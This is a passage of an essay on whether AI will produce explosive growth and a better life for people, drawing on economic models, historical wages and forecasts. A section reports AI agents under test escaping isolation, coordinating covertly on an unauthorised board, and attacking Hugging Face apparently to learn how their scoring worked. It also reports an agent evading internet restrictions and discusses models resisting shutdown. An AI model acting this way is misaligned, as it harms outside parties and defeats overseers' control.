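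Aghion and his co-authors' model still allows an explosion. Growth keeps accelerating if machines take over every task in production, and output can become infinite at a finite date if machines take over every task in research. Weak links delay the gains. Suppose again that σ is 0.5 and that machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts. Output doubles when machines do half the tasks, and it reaches ten times its original level at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. If people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, output would rise fourfold at half and a hundredfold at 90%, but most of the gains would still come when few tasks were left to automate.

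Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tested this theory against US history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave. These results are preliminary. In February, Marginal Revolution published the abstract of an earlier version, which gave a gap of at least five points using a slightly different comparison.

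Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which every machine improves at the pace of Moore's law, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come much earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

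Critics of the weak-link argument can also question the elasticity. Estimates range from below one to above one, and the table shows how much that difference matters. These estimates are based on past technologies, which firms usually had to fit around human workers. Firms built around AI might find ways to avoid the slow steps. But people may still want some things because a person provides them, and AI can't create more land in central London.

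Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may speed up the harm from AI while they slow the benefits. AI has to improve most of the links before growth accelerates, but someone could do great damage by using it to break a single one, such as the financial system. Moll and Imas likewise include the absence of destructive cyberattacks among five conditions for double-digit growth. The others are fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investment, and explosive progress from automated research.

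### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of a surge in the data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year and asked whether computers and software were starting to replace other inputs on a large scale. In his model, growth can accelerate even if innovation doesn't. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the technology embodied in capital improves by a steady 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates because the fast-improving part of the economy gradually becomes most of it.

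Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as such an economy approaches the singularity:

| Sign | Result | Time to singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it had slowed | None given |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | More than 100 years |
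| Capital per unit of output rises faster and faster | No | None given |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | More than 100 years |
| Productivity rises faster in industries outside information technology | No | None given |

In his last test, Nordhaus checked for progress missing from official statistics. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that these statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should have had unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind up to 2014.

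He concluded that the singularity was not near, and published an updated version of the paper in 2021. His tests are good evidence that the surge had not begun by the 2010s. They are much weaker as a forecast for the next century, because you can't predict a future break by extending a slow trend. All the data also come from before AI could do much office work.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six signs, with set rules for judging how strongly each points to a takeoff. It cautions that even positive signs would not prove that explosive growth was coming. Such signs are also hard to read. For example, in a forthcoming paper, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues estimate that software-producing industries, about 6% of the US economy outside farming, contributed more than 40% of the speedup since 2017 in total factor productivity, which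 is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. That could be the start of what Nordhaus was looking for, or just one fast-growing sector.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin came to a similar question by looking at the price of computing. He reviewed Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review* (2005). In October 2026 he reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it already contained the analysis economists now needed.

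Quiggin took Moore's law seriously. If chips double in speed every two years, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. If people then used computers for much the same things as before, computing would become practically free and stop contributing to growth, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, and each sector it took over would begin to improve at the pace of computing. This had happened in communications, where, by his figures, productivity grew by 4% or 5% a year for decades, then by 70% a year from around 1990. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

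Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in how much people buy when the price falls by 1%. When computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, total spending on it changes by a factor of 1,000^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. Spending rises about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls to about a thirty-second of its former level if it is 0.5. It stays the same only if the elasticity is 1, and even an elasticity of 1.1 would double it, while 0.9 would halve it. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, since steady growth depends on the elasticity staying very close to 1.

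Americans use vastly more computing than they did in the 1980s, but spending on it has so far remained at a few percent of GDP. Quiggin suggested in 2005 that this may be because, in tasks like weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last, so exponentially cheaper computers produce only steady progress. The same is true of reducing a language model's error.

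As a more everyday example of uneven progress, he said that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the US, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied that publishing contracts caused the delay, since a local publisher or a legal download would have got the book to him much sooner. That makes the delay a different kind of weak link, one that faster machines can't fix.

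Quiggin didn't rule out a surge in 2005 and still doesn't. In a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he writes that AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving most others largely unaffected. People would still benefit a great deal, but most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. He finds this a bit more plausible than AI taking over the economy, and adds that "no one can tell for sure."

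### Gordon and Acemoglu

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made the best-known historical case for pessimism in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014, despite the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, running water and the car had changed almost everything people did, a change that could happen only once. Computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work, and gave productivity a single strong boost that faded after about 2004.

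Gordon's critics reply that new technologies take time to pay off. Factory owners at first used electric motors to drive machinery designed around a central steam engine. Productivity rose decades later, after they rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe a J-curve, in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation that statisticians don't count as output, so measured productivity is at first too low and later too high. This is a reasonable account of electricity, but it is hard to test on a technology that is still new, because one that will pay off later and one that never will both look disappointing in the early years.

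The most influential low estimate for AI comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years.
- It would save 27% of labour costs on each.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost.

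Total factor productivity would therefore rise by just under 0.7% over the whole decade. GDP would rise by about 1%, because higher productivity also attracts some investment.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different figures and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, so the method doesn't always give pessimistic results. Acemoglu took his cost savings from early experiments with language models and the 23% from a study of computer vision, and models have improved a great deal since then. His method is also designed for small changes and leaves out most of what AI might add by speeding up science or creating new products.

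Acemoglu's estimate works best as a baseline. An economist who predicts much more growth has to show which of its four numbers is too low, or which effect it leaves out. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, suggests that Acemoglu is too pessimistic because he doesn't use the latest AI himself, but even if that were true, it wouldn't show a mistake in the calculation. Mallaby also concedes that companies will take a while to reorganise around AI.

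### The $44 trillion scenario

The very fast growth that Clark described to the IMF came from a scenario by economists at Anthropic. In that scenario, US output would rise from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. That is an increase of about 43%, or a little over 9% a year for four years, though Asianet Newsable called it nearly 50%.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, so none of the growth is inflation. In the technical report behind it, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the scenario runs from mid-2026 to January 2030. Output rises by 40% in those three and a half years, or about 10% a year on average, and growth reaches 15.4% in the final year.

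This is the most extreme of three scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of them. The main assumptions are much like Acemoglu's:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
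| Productivity gain on that work | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | Not given | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | Not given | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth in the final year | Not given | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

For the extreme scenario to come true, the share of work done with AI would have to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years, and firms would need to build or buy enough equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors respond strongly to higher returns. With a much weaker response, GDP ends up 21% rather than 32% above the path without AI. But they also make some cautious assumptions, leaving out rapid progress in robots and setting the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, which allows for weak links.

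The scenario doesn't fit well with Clark's larger argument to the IMF that AI would change the economy by speeding up science. In the model, almost all the extra growth comes from AI doing existing office work. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas accumulate slowly. Korinek and colleagues call this finding surprising and say it is probably a lower bound, since they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one economist who reviewed the work thought it underestimated how much AI could accelerate technology. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

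The extreme scenario weakens Moll and Imas's claim that double-digit growth requires, among other conditions, explosive progress from automated research. The scenario reaches double-digit growth without such progress, at least for a short time. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Growth in the scenario's final year is close to that limit.

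Nordhaus's tests would quickly detect such a future. In his numerical example, growth starts to accelerate once capital receives more than 80% of income, a point he expected to be more than a century away. In the extreme scenario, capital's share rises from 40% to 55% by 2030. If it kept rising at that pace, it would pass 80% before 2040.

Clark has usually been more cautious. He predicted growth of 3% to 5% in an earlier interview, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, on Conversations with Tyler. In September he expected AI to get "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). This view is closer to the substantial scenario than to the one he described in Bangkok. The public seems to agree. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed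 their answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030.

The International Monetary Fund's own staff estimated in 2025 that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to world output between 2025 and 2030. By comparison, the modest scenario adds 0.4 points to US growth by its final year, and the extreme scenario adds more than 13.

### Productivity and adoption so far

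According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. He argued that the economy was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. His estimate for 2025 is still below the roughly 3% a year that the US averaged during the internet boom from 1995 to 2004, which did not lead to a singularity.

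It isn't clear how much of the increase came from AI. The share of US working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI made people 35% more productive in those hours, the extra use would have added about 0.6% to output, less than half of the difference between 2025 and the earlier average. The effect would be smaller if people didn't use all the time they saved to produce more.

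Firms are adopting AI steadily. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of US firms used it in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share at 22% eight months later. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for a single task, so Korinek and colleagues start from a much lower figure for the share of work done with AI.

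None of this yet distinguishes between the three scenarios, which hardly differ until after 2027. Anton Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity.

Software is the best place to look for early results, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The weak-link formula gives the same result if the elasticity is 0.5 and the work that became 2.8 times as productive was originally about 36% of the total. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. On those figures, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 56%. Downloads did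 not rise to match the extra releases, so much of the new software may have been of little use to anyone.

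## From economic growth to better lives

The last step in the golden-age argument is that a surge in output would make life better for people in general. Kurzweil, Altman, Musk and Amodei have all made specific promises about this, all with conditions attached.

### What the golden age contains

Kurzweil's central promise is a longer life. He told The Guardian in 2024 that by the early 2030s scientific progress would give people back each year they lose to ageing, though some would still die in accidents. Between 1960 and 2019, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old American rose from about 14 years to just under 20, or about one month per year. Gains would have to come more than ten times as fast to fulfil his prediction. He also expects people and computers to merge by around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). At a TED conference in 2018, he predicted a universal basic income, a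 regular payment to everyone, in rich countries by the early 2030s and worldwide by the end of the 2030s.

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thought that people with both, and "good governance", could in theory have anything else. Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes his reassurance that people would still love their families and "swim in lakes".

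Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) takes the main thesis of Altman's essay to be that AI is "all upside". That isn't quite fair, since Altman warned that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He also wanted developers to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and then to keep superintelligence from becoming too concentrated in any person, company or country. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman names the right conditions but hardly explains how anyone would meet them.

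Musk said in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and people would do it much as they now play sports or video games. He had earlier promised a "universal high income" instead of a basic one, in what he called a benign scenario. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* covers poverty, peace and work as well as medicine. In what he calls a "dream scenario", developing countries' economies would grow by 20% a year after powerful AI arrives. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years.

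Amodei's projections don't quite follow from growth of 20% a year, which makes an economy about 2.5 times as large in five years and 6.2 times as large in ten. He puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, and China's is about $13,000, so the region would still be slightly below China's current level after ten years. Its population also grows by about 2.5% a year, which would keep income per person below $10,000 after a decade. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, at about $75,000 per person, but India, now at about $2,700, would reach only about $17,000 in ten years, even with no population growth.

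Amodei is less confident about AI's effects on society than about its effects on medicine. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less sure about economic growth, because corruption and weak institutions hold it back. He also sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace, since better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators.

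Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that gains a lead in AI, blocks its rivals' access to advanced chips and shares the benefits with countries that join. But a coalition strong enough to set terms for everyone else could also use that power against its own citizens. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that automated drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

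### What more output can buy

More output would go a long way towards meeting some of these promises and do very little for others.

| Promise | What more output could provide | What it would leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, healthier lives | Treatments and clinics | Who can get them, and whether people accept them |
| An end to poverty | Food, housing and medicine | Whether those who own these things share them |
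| Basic or high income | Something to tax | Whether governments tax it and keep paying |
| Optional work | Machines that do the work | How people live without wages, and what they do all day |
| Peace and democracy | Very little | Almost everything |
| Merger with machines | The devices | Whether people want them |

A worldwide shortage of output explains less of today's poverty than it once did. The world produces about $14,000 a year per person, yet roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But growth still matters a great deal. More than two billion people lived below that line in 1990, and most of those who have since escaped did so because their own countries' economies grew, above all China's.

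A universal high income would at least be affordable in a fast-growing economy. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists described, US output rises by about $13.6 trillion by 2030, or roughly $40,000 for each American. But to pay everyone that much, the government would have to tax away the whole gain, and investors who expected such a tax would probably not build the machines.

Musk has also predicted that money will lose its relevance. It would still be useful wherever people compete for things that machines can't make more of. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods. If everyone becomes ten times richer, everyone can have a better house, but no more people can have the best view in town or a higher rank than their neighbours.

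It is also unclear how far money improves people's lives when they need to work less. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The people who received more worked about 1.3 hours less each week than the others. They felt less stressed in the first year, but this faded by the second. The payments were temporary and most people around the recipients still had jobs, so the trial can't show what life would be like if almost nobody worked.

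In the essay's section on work, Amodei argues that people don't need to be the best at something to find it worthwhile. He cites the time he spends swimming and playing video games, and thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships. He finds the economic problem harder. He writes that the current economic system will no longer make sense once AI is cheap and better than people at almost everything, and he suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

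In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind considers what governments should do if work provides meaning that money can't replace. He contrasts a basic income, which replaces only the wage, with a job guarantee, which protects the work itself. In liberal political theory, the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good, and he thinks AI would make that neutrality harder to maintain. It is hard to choose between the two policies without deciding how much work matters.

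### Wages in the industrial revolution

Britain's industrial revolution is the most obvious test of whether a surge in output benefits ordinary people. The economic historian Robert Allen examined it in *Engels' Pause* (2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
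| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its original level and wages to about 2.5 times, so wages nearly caught up. But they grew by less than 0.2% a year in the first 60 years, so someone born in 1780 would have been 60 before wages began to rise quickly.

Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital. The new technology increased the demand for machines, factories and cities, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Capitalists invested much of those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity.

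Other historians put more weight on the long wars with France, which ended in 1815, and on a population that roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century. Gregory Clark used different price data and found that wages began to rise earlier. If he is right, the pause was shorter than Allen thinks, though few historians would say workers shared fully in the gains from the start.

Health took even longer to improve. In 1841, a newborn in England and Wales could expect to live about 41 years, and in Manchester and Liverpool fewer than 30. National life expectancy didn't reach the low fifties until about 1911. Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine, attributed most of the improvement to better food, which rising wages had made affordable. The historian Simon Szreter answered that cities became healthier only after local governments had built sewers and supplied clean water,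 and that these governments spent much more on such work once ordinary people could vote in local elections.

Workers also gained power while wages were catching up. Parliament gave trade unions legal protection in 1871 and extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884. It's hard to tell how much of the wage growth these reforms caused, because the economy was also changing in the way Allen describes.

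Faster growth could shorten a pause of this kind. Allen argues that it ends once investors have built enough capital, and an economy growing by 10% or 15% a year would reach that point much sooner than nineteenth-century Britain did. No similar mechanism would make parliaments pass laws or cities build sewers faster. Allen's explanation also depends on production requiring both machines and workers, so more machines might not raise wages if they could do all the work themselves.

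### Power and cheap technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a new technology raises most people's incomes only if it makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. A machine that replaces people without creating new work for them does not meet the first condition. They give the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton from its seeds, as an example of a technology that did not meet the second. It made the American South much richer, but it also led planters to extend slavery to new land.

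Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that people can choose which technologies to develop. They say the railways helped British workers by creating many new kinds of job, and that AI developers could likewise aim for tools that help people instead of replacing them. A single company has little reason to make that choice if replacing people is more profitable.

The strongest reply is that inventors can't keep most of the value of their inventions. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total benefit from their innovations since 1948, while nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Amodei gives the example of mobile phones, which began as a luxury and then spread across sub-Saharan Africa without need for charity.

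Both arguments are partly right because they concern different things. Competition makes a technology cheap, which helps everyone who has money to spend, but it doesn't ensure that people have an income. Someone who had lost their job would benefit greatly from a free AI doctor but would still need money for rent.

### When employers need fewer people

There are early signs that AI has made it harder to start a career. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread loss of jobs. AI may be doing the simpler tasks companies used to give beginners, but higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. If the gap lasts, it could affect older workers too, since most experts first learned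 their trade as beginners.

Some economists expect comparative advantage to keep people employed even if AI becomes better at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they can live on the pay. Suppose an hour of machine time replaces 1,000 hours of human programming but only ten hours of human bookkeeping. If machines are scarce, their owners do best to use them for programming and hire people to keep the books. But if anyone can rent a machine for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents an hour for bookkeeping.

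*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the common comparison of workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960. The post argues that people differ from horses because they can use and own new technology and are harder to replace. It adds that people who own AI will spend some of their profits on things that other people make. These are good reasons to expect wages to hold up for a while, but the post concedes that its case rests on plausibility and history rather than mathematical deduction. The argument about ownership also applies only to people who own something.

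If people did lose their economic value, they could lose political power with it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that can sell oil has much less reason to educate its people and keep them healthy than one that depends on taxes from workers. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew by more than 20% a year on average in the decade after oil production took off in the mid-1990s, about as fast as in Amodei's dream scenario. Yet a 2006 survey found that about three-quarters of its people were poor.

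Norway also found oil and put much of the income into a fund for the whole country. But it was already a democracy with strong institutions, and its people kept working and paying taxes. The comparison suggests countries should decide how to share the gains from AI while their workers still have some leverage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument beyond government. Companies serve people partly because they need customers and staff, and states listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually fills these roles, people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. This assumes that voting and public opinion would have little effect without economic leverage. Pensioners are a partial counterexample because they have great political influence despite doing little paid work, but they live among relatives and voters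 who expect to grow old themselves.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposes wage insurance and tax incentives to slow job losses, followed if necessary by long-term income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share of the wealth. Ownership might protect people better than a basic income, because a government could cut a basic income in a single budget and people who no longer work can't strike in protest.

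*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds "Fat chance" to Amodei's claim in an earlier essay that private giving by the rich is a large part of the solution. The doubt about voluntary giving is reasonable, but Amodei also said in that essay that the problem would ultimately require government action, and he supported progressive taxation.

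The same growth could widen the gap between countries. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch 30 seconds apart. They stay 30 seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as the leader speeds up. Suppose a poor country adopts each new technology ten years after a rich one, and both economies otherwise grow at the same rate. The delay makes the rich country about 1.2 times as rich as the poor one at 2% growth, 2.6 times at 10%, and more than six times at 20%. People in the poor country could still be far better off than before, so whether this counts as a golden age depends partly on how much relative position matters.

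### Why the same power could bring disaster

Good's promise depended on a machine "docile enough" to control, and Vinge expected the human era to end soon after superhuman intelligence arrived.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the danger famous in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article for *Wired* in 2000. He had become worried after a conversation with Kurzweil. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might let a small group cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread. Joy wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

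Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought only a totalitarian government could enforce a broad ban. He thought a ban would also deprive people of the benefits and push the research underground, which would keep responsible scientists from developing defences. He favoured narrower limits, such as not building machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

The abilities that make AI useful can also cause harm. In his lecture to the IMF, Jack Clark said that getting better at programming had also made AI systems much better at cyberattacks, and that the good and bad effects were "bound up, inseparably". A system that can find security flaws for a software's owner to repair can also find them for a criminal to exploit. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker may need only one.

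AI could also cause harm without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by rewarding results they can measure, and the measure is never exactly what they want. A weak model that exploits the difference may only cheat on a test. A much more capable one could take control of computers or money, because these help with almost any task, and could resist being switched off, because it couldn't then finish the task.

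Amodei rejects the view that this must end in catastrophe, and he finds the theoretical arguments that AI will inevitably seek power too tidy. But AI models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways, and he thinks some of that behaviour could become persistent and destructive as they grow more capable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage without quick and intelligent action.

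### The Hugging Face attack and calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

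METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That fits the concern about imperfect measures, since the agents seriously damaged security in pursuit of something as trivial as a test score. They also got out of an environment that one of the leading developers had built to contain them, which Vinge had thought people would be unable to prevent, though this isn't evidence that AI systems want to rule the world. The podcast in which Altman called the singularity "hugely positive" came out five days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

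The leading companies then began to call for a slower pace. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Later that month, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models.

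These calls are unusual because they come from people who would profit from going faster. They are also hard to act on without a law. Each company would rather have everyone slow down than be in a dangerous race, but it gains most if only its rivals slow down. Amodei had already proposed binding rules modelled on aviation, under which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block unsafe ones.

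### The "age of miracles"

On 10 November, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock-market debut, in which Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in probably less than a decade. According to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, he promised an "age of miracles" if "we do this right", and said AI companies had to manage the risks to earn society's trust.

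The promise was bolder than some of his other statements that year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year. In August he wrote that talk of AI curing cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people found it deceptive, according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Dave Ricks, the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, said such rapid cures would be amazing but were unlikely.

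Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of the AI industry, questions the motive behind the promise in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (2026). Torres thinks Amodei really wants AI to invent radical enhancements that would eventually replace humanity with a supposedly superior successor, and that he talks about curing disease to make this sound acceptable. Torres's main evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about "biological freedom", meaning people's full control over their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Torres equates this with "morphological freedom", an older transhumanist idea about the right to transform one's own body.

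Amodei's text supports part of this. He does want people to be able to change themselves in ways that go far beyond curing disease, and the video for investors emphasised the cures. But he published the passage in 2024, so he probably wasn't trying to hide it, and it describes a choice for each person, not a plan to replace everyone. He also wrote that it would be wrong to force people to accept new technologies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he said he found some of the risks of digital human minds disquieting, and worried that attempts to make people more intelligent could make them unstable or hungry for power.

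Torres also asks whether the benefits of AI are worth its dangers, and lists failures at airlines, banks and Microsoft in the days before the article. Torres concedes that AI and cyberattacks may have had nothing to do with any of them, so these failures add little to the case. The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence. Individual choice also settles less than Amodei's phrase suggests. Parents who saw other people's children becoming healthier and more intelligent might feel they had to enhance their own, and nobody outside the AI companies has much say in how quickly parents will face that decision.

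## The charge of wishful thinking

Critics have long accused believers in a coming golden age of wishful thinking, which means believing something beyond what the evidence supports because one wants it to be true. The charge combines three claims that are easy to confuse: believers have a motive, the motive changes their forecasts, and the forecasts are false.

Wanting a forecast to come true doesn't make it false. Cancer patients desperately want new drugs to work, and some drugs do. The wish may not even affect what someone believes. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan, then 54 and feeling his age, wrote that he "would love to believe" the singularity was coming soon, but he didn't believe it.

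Wishes bias forecasts in other fields. In 2008 the psychologists Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor asked fans of American football to predict results every week for a season. The fans expected too much of their favourite teams, and they were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks, even though they had an incentive to be accurate. People who forecast AI are probably not immune, but the study didn't measure how large the effect is for them.

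### Nordmann's essay

*Singular Simplicity* (2008), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, appeared in the same special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* and calls the case for the singularity "shot through with sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking, and irresponsibility". Nordmann begins by denying that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought that only information technology and the birth-control pill had changed life as much in his own time.

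He was wrong about some of the details. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted US death rate from stroke had fallen by about 70% since 1970, and the rate from cancer had been falling since 1991. He also said that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all. Thirteen years later, hundreds of millions of people received mRNA vaccines, which use fatty nanoparticles to carry mRNA into cells.

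Nordmann's comparison also depends on which inventions he chose. One reader replied with a long list of changes since 1957, from credit cards to MRI scanners. Another joked that the essay's illustrated timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Kurzweil's milestone charts have the same selection problem. Still, Nordmann's main point holds up fairly well, since Robert Gordon later reached a similar conclusion from productivity figures. But it counts only against the idea of steadily accelerating change. As the first reader pointed out, an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve itself, whether or not technology was already accelerating.

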